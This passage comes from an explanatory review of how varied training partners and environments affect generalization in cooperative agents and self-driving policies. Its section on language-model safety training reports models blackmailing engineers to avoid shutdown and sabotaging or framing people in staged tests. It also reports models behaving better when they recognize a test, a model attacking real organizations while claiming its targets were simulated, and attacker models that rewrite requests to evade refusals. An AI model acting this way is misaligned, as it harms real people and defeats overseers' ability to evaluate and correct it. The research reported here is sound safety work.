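where the expected return is an average over kitchens and partners, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The next state depends on what the partner does, so the network can predict it well only if z contains information about the partner. When the researchers removed this task, cross-play performance clearly dropped.

The first test of the combined method was a foraging game inspired by neuroscience experiments. Two agents earn a reward only when both reach the same one of two goals and stay there. All the methods did well with familiar partners and familiar goal positions. Ordinary self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals were in new positions. Self-play across many environments, the method of Jha and colleagues, handled new positions but did worse with new partners. When both the positions and the partners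 were new, it reached about half the score of the combined method.

In Overcooked, the combined method had the highest cross-play score in the five standard kitchens, although it had never trained in them and most of its competitors had. In 100 new kitchens, the agents trained in a single kitchen failed again, including those from the maximum-entropy population and CoMeDi. The combined method also did better than self-play across kitchens.

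73 people each played one game with each of six agents in one of two standard kitchens. Their teams scored significantly higher with the combined method's agent than with any other. They also rated it higher for adapting to them and lower for frustrating them and getting in their way.

Some of this adaptation is visible inside the network. The researchers could use z to tell better than chance whether a partner was an early, middle or late copy, and their accuracy improved as the game went on. When they applied the same test to the human games, the people it classed as late copies reported the most experience with Overcooked. The cooperator's behavior also changed with its partner. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was skilled and left the other pot to the partner. When its partner was weak, it walked to the pot that needed only one more onion, so that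 at least one soup would get cooked.

It is somewhat unclear how much of the improvement in the study comes from the varied partners. Zhang and colleagues did not include E3T in their comparison, though it scored highest with people in the earlier study. The combined method also used far more training, since training six partners and a cooperator for 3 billion steps each takes 21 billion steps, seven times what Jha and colleagues gave a single agent. Finally, the combined method included the prediction task, which might also have improved the self-play agents it beat if they had trained with it.

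Greater partner diversity alone does not explain the result. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the members of each partner population act in the same situation, on a scale where 0 means they all act alike. Their population scored 0.30 on average, compared with 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play, 0.34 for the maximum-entropy population and 0.43 for CoMeDi. But an average can be high even when some members are nearly identical. In one kitchen, two members of the maximum-entropy population differed by only 0.005, while the most similar pair in Zhang's population differed by 0.09.

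### Why the two studies disagree

Jha and colleagues concluded that training in varied environments can prepare an agent for new partners better than training with varied partners. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that varied environments alone left a large gap. Both can be right, because varying the environment removes some conventions but leaves others.

A convention tied to one place, such as using the left-hand pot, stops working when the pots move, but one that works everywhere survives. An agent would not learn whether strangers keep left by practicing in a thousand corridors of different lengths and colors. Zhang and colleagues saw such conventions survive in their partner population. Its members had all trained across many kitchens, yet in the ring-shaped kitchen some tended to set off clockwise and others counterclockwise.

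The tasks also differ in how often the layout makes one choice clearly better. When Jha and colleagues placed the agents and the green squares at random, one way of dividing the squares was probably shorter most of the time, so two sensible agents would choose it without any convention. In the foraging game, the agents have to pick the same goal, and they may not be able to predict their partner's choice from the goals' positions alone. An appendix to Jha's study supports this explanation. When the researchers added a second pair of squares, which gave the agents four winning strategies, the score of the agents from varied environments fell from 0.93 to 0.40, still above Fictitious Co-Play's 0.25.

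Jha and colleagues had also tried to combine the two kinds of variety, but when they trained E3T agents across many kitchens, cross-play scores in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. The variety in partners came from making their actions partly random. Such partners are unpredictable but have no convention to learn, so they resemble the unspecialized cooks in Charakorn's study. Zhang's partners were frozen and consistent, and the prediction task encouraged the cooperator to learn about them. Jha and colleagues themselves blamed the added noise and thought that larger networks and longer training might have helped. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of partner using the same network and amount of training.

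### How often should an agent meet each partner?

All of these methods draw partners from a pool, usually with equal probability. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, argue that this choice deserves more attention, since nobody knows how common each kind of partner will be in deployment. They treat training as a game in which the agent chooses a policy π and an imaginary adversary chooses the distribution β over partners. The adversary can change how often each partner appears, but not how the partner plays, so it cannot create saboteurs. The agent looks for the policy that achieves

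max over π of min over β of U(π, β),

where U is the average return.

For example, suppose the football robot has to choose a side before the first pass of a match, and it scores 1 if the ball comes to that side and 0 otherwise. Nine of its ten training partners always pass left, and one always passes right. If it meets all ten equally often, it learns to always wait on the left, which averages 0.9 in training but scores 0 with the partner who passes right. The adversary would make that partner more common until favoring either side no longer raised the robot's score. The robot would then learn to choose at random, which guarantees an average of 0.5 with any mix of these ten partners. But if nine out of ten real partners pass left, it averages 0.4 less per match than it would by always waiting on the left.

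A partner who never passes gives every policy a return of 0, just as an unsolvable maze does, so Villin and colleagues also developed a version based on regret. They recommend using return when performance must never fall below a certain level, as in surgery, and regret when the aim is to avoid doing much worse than was possible.

The training partners differed in how much they cared about others' rewards and how strongly they avoided losses, and they learned in separate groups of different sizes. In several tasks, including a cooking game, the minimax agents were more robust than agents trained by self-play, by fictitious play or with each partner equally likely, even when teammates adapted during the game. But the guarantee covers only mixtures of training partners, so it doesn't extend to a partner who passes down the middle.

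### Drivers who share the road but not the destination

Traffic mixes cooperation and competition, since all drivers want to avoid a crash but each also wants to get through the junction first. In 2025, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built a simulator called GigaFlow and trained a driving policy in it by self-play, without any recordings of human drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that training took ten days and covered 1.6 billion kilometers of simulated driving.

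One network controls all the traffic in GigaFlow, including pedestrians and cyclists. The program draws separate reward weights for each agent, such as how much a driver values speed over comfort, and gives them to the network as an input. The same network can therefore drive one car cautiously and the next impatiently. This produces a varied population without training a separate network for each member. The researchers then tested the policy zero-shot on outside benchmarks, where it was robust enough to become the standard that later systems try to match.

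Scale alone doesn't seem to produce this robustness. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* trained drivers by self-play for 100 billion steps without the randomized weights. Drivers trained with a simple reward almost never caused a collision in traffic with other self-play drivers, but they caused more in traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard set of rules for simulated cars. Longer training did not close the gap.

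Training on varied maps helps driving agents handle unfamiliar traffic, much as training in varied kitchens helps cooking agents work with unfamiliar partners. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) trained driving agents through self-play on different numbers of maps and tested them among cars that followed the same rules.

| Training maps | Driving score (0 to 1) | Runs with an at-fault collision |
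|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 42.8% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 28.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.88 | 3.2% |
| 50,000 | 0.89 | 3.8% |

With 100 maps, adding half an hour of recorded human driving cut the collision figure from 28.9% to 16.8%. Human data may be particularly useful for learning conventions, which an agent cannot work out from the rules of the task. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play drivers can drift from human habits and become hard for people to predict.

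GigaFlow's population also has limits. The simulator's maps are all synthetic, as *TerraZero* (2026) notes, and its pedestrians and cyclists move by the same equations as its cars, according to *SHRED* (2026). Randomizing rewards changes the agents' goals but not how they can move, so pedestrians still can't step sideways.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to apply GigaFlow's ideas to the streets of Tartu, Estonia. The policies trained only on a map of that city and did worse than GigaFlow on two outside benchmarks, CARLA and Waymax. The randomized rewards produced the intended variety of driving styles, but the policies ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate. A policy that has driven only with versions of itself may learn to expect other cars to brake, because in training they usually did. Cautious and impatient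 versions can share that expectation, but a human driver who is looking at a phone may not brake.

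## Does varied safety training make language models behave well in unfamiliar situations?

The agents in the previous sections had to stay skilled when conditions changed. A language model also has to stay honest and harmless. Developers first train it to predict text, a stage called *pretraining*, and later train it on examples of good conduct, such as declining to help a user make a weapon. Many of these examples are chats, but companies now also use the models as agents that read email, run programs and act on what they find. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may not have learned what to do when it reads in a company's email that an engineer plans to shut it down.

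In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published tests in which models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas and sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's own models did this. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools. The researchers think that where safety training gives a model little guidance, the model falls back on its pretraining, which includes many stories about machines that turn on people. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, as if part of its training applied only to a character named Claude.

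### The right action without the reason

The researchers measured misconduct with three kinds of scenario, in which the model could try to reach a goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing somebody for a crime. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 chose misconduct in 22% of trials.

The researchers tried to fix this by training Sonnet 4 on scenarios very similar to those in the tests. They had Claude generate the scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted the temptation to misbehave, totaling 30 million *tokens* (words and word fragments). After this training, Sonnet 4 still misbehaved in 15% of trials.

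The researchers then generated new answers with an extra instruction, for example to admit uncertainty and work within society's rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The AI in these transcripts also refused, but it more often discussed the ethics of its choice instead of just ignoring the temptation. Training on the best of these sets cut the rate to about 3%. Results were similar when the researchers trimmed the sets to the same number of transcripts, so size doesn't explain the difference.

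If a model has trained on near-copies of a test, a good score on that test is weak evidence of how it will behave in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built conversations unlike the test, in which the user faces a dilemma and the AI only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automatic defenses should go without a person's approval. Claude discusses the risks and says that the people responsible should set the limit. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

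| Further training of Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice conversations | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice-trained model also did best on a broader automated assessment of misconduct. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on such scenarios. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

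### Tools that nobody needs

The advice conversations differ from the test-like scenarios in several ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of variety. Another experiment in the same study varied only the context around a request. It started with reinforcement-learning environments in which a user makes a harmful request or tries to trick the model into answering one. The topics varied widely, but most conversations had either a short *system prompt* (a developer's standing instructions to the model) or none.

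Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to some of these environments and wrote longer, more varied system prompts, but kept the users' messages the same. Some of the prompts described a setting in which helping with the harmful request would supposedly be acceptable. The tools were never useful for the request, and a person was always present in the conversation, so even the altered environments looked little like the blackmail tests.

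Kutasov and colleagues trained an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 on several mixtures. It improved faster on the three kinds of scenario when the mixture included the altered environments. They call the effect "small but significant" and show it in training curves, without giving a percentage. Faster improvement may not mean a better model at the end of training. The experiment also changed tools and system prompts together, so either could be responsible. Still, the result resembles those of other researchers who added irrelevant objects to a simulated table or irrelevant text to a simulated shop. The added tools and system prompts contain nothing useful, but they probably make it harder for a model to learn to behave well only in what looks like a plain chat.

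### Rewarding good traits in 5% of training

In June 2026, OpenAI published a related study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, which trained models with rewards, whereas Anthropic had mostly used example answers. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and care about irreversible damage. A language model then wrote conversations that each test one trait in one of twelve domains, such as health, law or engineering. In one conversation, a manager wants to update the software of 620 warehouse robots within the hour so that their lights look brighter for a visitor. A model answers well if it looks for a way to avoid the update, or limits it to a few idle robots and prepares to reverse it.

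Each conversation came with its own grading criteria, which determined the reward. These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's standard material made up the rest. A second model was trained on the standard material alone, with the same amount of computation.

The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests from outside the training data, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The tests covered deception, cheating on programming tasks, harmful advice and many other behaviors. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

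The researchers then restricted the 5% to conversations about health. This model beat the standard one on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On programming tasks designed to be impossible, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. A model trained without any health or science conversations still improved on health tests.

Some of the improvement may come from caution. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the standard model, and 2.7% compared with 1.5% in everyday chats. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. The trait-trained model was also harder to corrupt. An instruction to play a bad medical adviser lowered its average score on five health tests by 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the standard model.

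### Many situations or a better lesson?

There are two possible explanations for why these models improved in situations so unlike their training. One is that training covers good conduct in so many settings that the model can't link it to any one of them. The other is that the number of settings matters less than what the model learns in them, such as a reason for refusing or a general habit of honesty. Researchers can test between these explanations by keeping the training situations the same and changing only what the model is taught in them.

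Both teams did this and found that the lesson mattered a great deal. A Claude model drafted each question and answer in the advice conversations, then rewrote them while consulting Anthropic's *constitution*, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Training on the conversations without rewriting the answers reduced misconduct only from 22% to 19%, while training without rewriting the questions reduced it to 2%. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept all the trait conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions instead of the traits. The model did not improve significantly on any of ten tests, whereas rewarding the traits had produced significant improvements on seven of them.

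Varied situations are therefore not enough without the right lesson, but they may still be necessary. The pipeline behind the advice conversations starts from many principles and generates many types of problem for each. The health conversations share a subject but can still test a model in very different ways. One might require it to withdraw a medical claim it can't support, and another to help somebody stop taking a drug safely. These experiments do not show how well the same lesson would carry over from ten situations instead of thousands. Kutasov and colleagues list diversity as one of the things that matter, and report that the gains from their different kinds of data add together.

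### One set of examples, two lessons

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, separated the lesson from the examples more cleanly. They wanted a model to prefer affordable things, but gave it only chats about cheese, in which the AI expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone who favors American products could have the same preferences. The training of the mouse that found its cheese in the corner also fit two possible goals, and the remedy there was to add levels in which those goals led to different places.

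Li and colleagues kept the training examples the same and added an explanation for them. They first trained two copies of a small model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, by affordability for one copy and by American values for the other. Both copies then trained on identical chats expressing those preferences. The first copy went on to prefer affordable art, clothes and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics, although the chats included no examples from those areas.

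The researchers then used documents of this kind to try to prevent blackmail and similar misconduct. The documents discussed a *model spec*, a written account of how a model should behave. The spec explained, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The example conversations that followed were short and involved no tools. In the tests, the model handled email for a company, discovered that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee.

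Training on the documents and conversations together reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning, but no documents, reduced it to 48% in the first model and 14% in the second. More conversations could partly make up for the missing documents. With 80,000 conversations and no documents, the second model's misconduct rate fell close to zero, as long as the conversations included reasoning.

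To compare covering more cases with giving more reasons, Li and colleagues extended a five-rule spec into two versions of equal length. One explained the values behind each rule, and the other split each rule into many subrules. Both lowered misconduct, but the explanations did more to stop models from misusing a rule to justify harm. One model did this 20% of the time with the original rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For the other model, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

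Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Most of these texts had nothing to do with blackmail, but the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefits of such texts lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Together, these experiments suggest that the lesson has a larger effect than extra variety in the surroundings, although they used different models and tests. They also make it harder to say which situations training covers. The coverage bound guarantees nothing for a situation missing from training, and to a person, a conversation about somebody else's dilemma looks different from a temptation the agent itself faces. Yet training on the first changed how the models behaved in the second. These language models seem to have grouped situations that a person might keep apart, whereas KataGo's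 network distinguished between attacks that a person would call the same, and developers can't tell in advance which will happen.

### An attacker that earns a bonus for variety

Safety training can also include an attacker, a model that rewrites harmful requests to get past another model's refusals. The defending model learns to refuse the new versions, and the two keep training against each other. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) found that this process tends to make the attacks less varied, which may leave the defender weak against other kinds of attack.

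*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counters this by rewarding the attacker for variety. It sorts attacks into a grid of 120 cells, by 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles, and gives the attacker a bonus for filling cells that hold few attacks so far. Successful attacks go into an archive. The defender trains on a mixture of new and archived attacks, favoring those that probably still work, much as AlphaStar's main agents kept playing the opponents that still beat them.

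Late in training, the attacks reached 88% of the cells, compared with 46% for MAGIC, an earlier method without the bonus. But they were not spread much more evenly. Their entropy matched that of an even spread over about 32 cells, compared with 29 for MAGIC. The archive of old attacks matched an even spread over about 74 cells, so it may have contributed more to the defender's training than the bonus did directly.

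Yu and colleagues tested the defenders with five automated attack methods not used in training, and with attacks that spread a request over several messages. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded against a 7-billion-parameter model. A request spread over several messages counts as successful if any of ten attempts worked.

| Defender | Five unseen methods, average | Attacks over several messages |
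|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55% | 95% |
| Trained with MAGIC | 30% | 85% |
| Trained with DACE | 25% | 79% |

Training against an attacker helped the defender resist attack methods it had not seen, and the more varied training helped a little further. The more varied training added both the bonus and the archive, so this comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of better memory. Every attack in training fitted into a single message, and the defender remained very weak against attacks that did not. Attackers who adapt to a defense can still get through, though it may take them longer. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time expert testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

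### When a model recognizes the test

Most of the evidence in this section comes from staged situations, and a model may detect that they are staged. For example, a language model might write both the training scenarios and the tests, and all of its fictional companies might have incriminating emails that are easy to find. Another model trained on these scenarios could learn to behave well in general, or only when a situation looks artificial. In either case it would fit the training data and pass every held-out test of the same kind, so the difference would appear only in real use.

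For example, imagine a model that misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 80% of tests, it misbehaves in 4% of them. If further training on staged scenarios teaches it to recognize 95%, the measured rate drops to 1%, although the model behaves just as badly in real use. Kutasov and colleagues give a related reason to avoid test-like training data: it can keep misconduct from showing up on the test without removing much of it elsewhere.

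Recent models often recognize when they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned that it was being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so checking a model's answers for signs of suspicion would miss most cases. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

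Anthropic now also checks a model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimates whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

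Other researchers have found conflicting evidence on whether models behave better when they recognize a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes work in which misbehavior increased after researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to test awareness, which suggests that this awareness had produced some of the good behavior. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Both findings can be true if test awareness affects behavior mainly when the model doesn't mention it.

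One reply to the objection is to test models on real requests. Sixteen of OpenAI's 53 tests use data from real use of its products, and the trait-trained model did better on 14 of them. Its average gain on those 16 was 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. Part of this difference could arise because the model recognizes artificial tests, but it could also arise because a model that already behaves well with ordinary users has less room to improve. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that the result does not rule out test awareness.

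Misconduct in staged blackmail scenarios fell after a model was trained on 3 million tokens of advice conversations, which look nothing like the test. These conversations give the model no practice at spotting staged scenarios, so the drop is better evidence of good behavior in unfamiliar situations than the same drop after test-like training would be. It isn't conclusive, because the model may already have been able to recognize the scenarios and may have become more inclined to act on that recognition.

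A mistaken belief about testing can also cause harm directly. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the exercise in simulation. The model often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

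Treating the real world as one more simulation can help a robot, but it is dangerous in a language model with tools, which may mistake a real company for an exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows that it thought the situation was simulated.

Good conduct is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the investigation, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test was the reason. Either would lower the rate of attacks, so the lower rate alone doesn't show which was responsible.

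## How can one measure whether a training population covers deployment?

The coverage bound depends on c, the largest ratio between how often a situation comes up in deployment and how often it comes up in training. Developers choose the training frequencies but seldom know the deployment ones, so they usually can't calculate c before release. They can instead measure how varied the training population is, and researchers have proposed several ways to do that. These measures can give different results for the same population, because some compare what its members do and others compare what the agent has to do in response.

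### Counting levels and agents

The simplest measure is the number of different levels or agents. A plain count ignores how often each one appears. If member i makes up a share p(i) of training, a count that allows for this is

effective number = 1 / Σ p(i)².

For 1,000 equally common levels, the effective number is 1,000. If one level takes up half of training and the other 999 share the rest equally, the effective number drops to about 4.

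*Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) varied the number of levels and the number of agents in four games. In HarvestPatch, six players pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so greedy players gain at first but ruin the harvest for everyone. In Traffic Navigation, eight players try to reach their goals without colliding. The other two games were Overcooked, with two cooks, and Capture the Flag, with two teams of two.

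The researchers first trained agents by self-play on 1 to 10,000 generated levels and tested them on 100 held-out levels. Each cell gives the average reward on training levels, then on test levels.

| Training levels | HarvestPatch | Traffic Navigation | Overcooked | Capture the Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 / 97 | 66 / 6 | 360 / 0.4 | 214 / 3 |
| 10 | 115 / 101 | 59 / 28 | 346 / 3 | 222 / 45 |
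| 100 | 114 / 110 | 60 / 51 | 352 / 103 | 174 / 129 |
| 1,000 | 114 / 110 | 59 / 59 | 297 / 245 | 159 / 148 |
| 10,000 | 115 / 113 | 59 / 59 | 284 / 274 | 162 / 151 |

McKee and colleagues conclude that the generalization gap approaches zero at around 1,000 levels. In Overcooked, however, agents trained on 1,000 kitchens still earned about 18% less reward in new kitchens than in familiar ones, and the gap became small only with 10,000 training kitchens.

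Training on more levels sometimes made agents worse on levels they had trained on. In Capture the Flag, the researchers compared all the agents on a level that every training set included. The agents' Elo rating on that level peaked at 1,245 with 100 training levels and fell to 1,124 with 10,000. On new levels, their rating kept rising, from 258 to 1,369.

An agent's reward also depended on how its companions had trained. In HarvestPatch, agents earned the most when they had trained on a single level and joined a group trained on 10,000 levels. They earned the least when they had trained on many levels and joined a group trained on few.

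### Differences in actions

A count of agents doesn't show whether they behave differently. McKee and colleagues therefore introduced *expected action variation*, which is roughly the chance that two random members of a population act differently in the same state. They collect states from games that the populations play, then record how often each agent chooses each action in those states. For agents i and j, the difference is

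d(i, j) = average over states s of ½ Σ |πᵢ(a | s) − πⱼ(a | s)|,

where the sum runs over all actions a, and πᵢ(a | s) is the probability that agent i chooses a in state s. Expected action variation is the average of d over all pairs of agents. It is 0 if they all act alike and 1 if no two ever choose the same action.

If each agent always takes the same action in a given state, d is the share of states in which the two act differently. This is not true of agents that act at random. Two agents that each toss a coin to choose between left and right will often move differently, but d is 0 because their probabilities match.

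In their second experiment, McKee and colleagues trained populations of 1, 2, 4 or 8 agents on a single level, and for Capture the Flag they also trained populations of 16. They then mixed agents from separate populations on the same level. Performance below is the average reward, or the Elo rating for Capture the Flag.

| Game | Expected action variation, 8 agents | Performance, 1 agent | Performance, 8 agents |
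|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | 0.49 | 192 | 184 |
| Traffic Navigation | 0.18 | 57 | 59 |
| Overcooked | 0.54 | 200 | 303 |
| Capture the Flag | 0.44 | 751 | 1,123 |

Larger populations were more varied in all four games, but performance improved only in Overcooked and Capture the Flag. Most of that improvement came from the first increases in population size, and going from 8 to 16 agents in Capture the Flag added just 22 points. The HarvestPatch populations were almost as varied as the Overcooked ones, yet training in them brought no benefit. So a high variation score doesn't mean the variation is useful. These tests used the training level, so they measure how agents cope with new companions on a familiar level, but not on a new one.

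### Three spins and three passes

Suppose the football robot can train with either of two groups of three teammates. Each teammate acts in ten situations during a match, and all three members of a group do the same thing in nine of them. In the first group, the teammates differ only in how they turn before a pass. One spins left, one spins right and one doesn't spin, but all three pass left. In the second group, nobody spins, but one passes left, one passes to the middle and one passes right. In both groups, any two members act differently in one situation out of ten, so expected action variation is 0.1.

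The robot scores 1 if it waits where the ball arrives and 0 otherwise. These are its payoffs with the first group:

| Robot waits | Spins left | Spins right | Doesn't spin |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In the middle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On the right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

And with the second:

| Robot waits | Passes left | Passes to the middle | Passes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
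| In the middle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| On the right | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A robot that trained only with the teammate who spins left would learn to wait on the left. Adding the rest of the first group would not change what it learns, because waiting on the left still scores 1 every time. With the second group, waiting on the left scores only a third on average. If each match has ten passes and the robot has memory, it does far better by going wherever the last ball went, since it then misses at most the first pass.

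Now suppose both robots get a new teammate who always passes right. The robot from the first group receives none of the ten passes, and the robot from the second receives at least nine. The spins might help a real neural network a little, as random textures help it learn to ignore color, but they don't require the robot to learn to follow the ball.

### Differences in outcomes

The payoff tables reveal a difference between the two groups that the action measure misses. McKee and colleagues note that researchers who study two-player zero-sum games often estimate diversity directly from such tables. One way to do this uses a determinant. Let v(i) be the column of payoffs for member i, and let K be the table of products

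K(i, j) = v(i) · v(j), with diversity = det K.

The determinant is 0 if any column is a weighted sum of the others. The first group's columns are identical, so its diversity is 0. The second group's diversity is 1.

However, payoffs can differ even when the robot has no reason to change what it does. A third group might have one teammate who always passes left and two who pass left 60% of the time, with one of those two otherwise passing to the middle and the other to the right. The determinant is about 0.03, but if the robot can't predict individual passes, waiting on the left is best with all three. The determinant also depends on the units of reward. Doubling every payoff multiplies it by 64 for a group of three, so researchers can compare populations only within one game.

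### Differences in what the agent has to do

*Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* calls two partners superficially different if the same best response works for both, as with the teammates who only spin. To measure deeper differences, it finds the best response to each partner and tries it with all the others. If C(i, j) is the return when partner i plays with the best response to partner j, then

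best-response diversity = Σ C(i, i) + Σ [ (C(i, i) − C(i, j)) + (C(i, i) − C(j, i)) ],

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different partners. The first sum is large when each partner does well with its own best response. The second is large when a response that suits one partner fails with another. The teammates who only spin score 3, and those who pass in three directions score 15.

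This measure can still prefer the wrong population. In a game from *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, two agents each walk to a corner of a grid, and their reward depends on which corners they reach:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The best response to any partner is to go to the same corner. Four partners who each head for a different corner therefore require four responses, and the formula gives them a score of 156. Two partners who head for A and two who head for B require only two responses, yet they score 200. The second group scores higher because larger differences in return raise the score, and the differences between A and B are the largest.

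*Minimum Coverage Sets* therefore counts the responses themselves. A set S of policies is a *coverage set* if it contains a best response to every possible partner:

for every partner σ, some π in S achieves R(π, σ) = max R(π′, σ), with the maximum over all policies π′.

Here R is the expected return. A *minimum coverage set* contains a best response to every partner, and removing any policy from it would leave some partner without one. A natural measure of a training population is the fraction of this set needed to best respond to all its members. The partners who head for four corners require the whole set, and the duplicated partners require half.

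In most games, nobody can list every possible partner, so the method in *Minimum Coverage Sets* trains a chosen number of partners together with a response to each. Each response has to beat the others with its own partner, but only by a small margin, so the method can still find C and D, where the rewards are smaller. It found all four corners, while two methods that reward large differences missed some. In a foraging game with six best responses, it found four or five, more than the other two methods.

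The researchers then trained agents with each method's partners and tested them with partners written by hand. Their method did best in the three games where it had found more best responses than the others. In the fourth, every method had found all of them, and the results were about equal. This is good evidence that covering more best responses helps, at least in small games with few sensible strategies. The test partners mostly followed simple rules, such as always going to the nearest corner.

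### Choosing partners for the test

The same idea can help researchers choose whom to test an agent with. If nine out of ten test partners call for the same response, an agent that knows only that response gets a good score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, developed a procedure to prevent this:

1. Train many candidate partners, each with the game's normal reward plus a bonus or penalty for certain events, such as picking up a dish.
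2. Train a best response to each candidate.
3. Count how often each event occurs when a candidate plays with its best response, and store the counts as a list θ(i).
4. Look for the group of candidates with the largest det K, where K(i, j) = θ(i) · θ(j).
5. Add earlier copies of the chosen partners, to include less skilled players.

Keeping the normal reward in step 1 discourages partners from sabotaging the game. The determinant in step 4 compares what the best responses do rather than what the partners do. Applying it to the partners' own behavior instead selected a group that required less varied responses.

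Raw scores would give too much weight to partners who are easy to play with. Wang and colleagues therefore divide an agent's return with each partner by the return of that partner's best response, then average the middle half of these ratios. If an agent delivers 8 soups with a partner and that partner's best response delivers 10, the agent's ratio is 0.8.

To check the procedure, they ranked five training methods in two Overcooked kitchens and compared the results with rankings from games with people. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means both rankings have the same order.

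| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Imitations of human players | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The low correlations for self-play agents are a reason to doubt a very common test. However, the evidence covers only two kitchens and five methods, and a correct ranking doesn't show that an agent is good enough to release.

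The new tests also showed that agents trained with existing methods did worse with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones, and that larger training populations helped less with the experts. Wang and colleagues suspect that these populations contain too few different experts. They also acknowledge that their own test partners may not fully represent those in deployment, because the selection of partners relies on events that a person has to choose. If nobody includes an event for standing in a doorway, the selection doesn't depend on whether partners do it.

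### Will varied partners be worth the cost?

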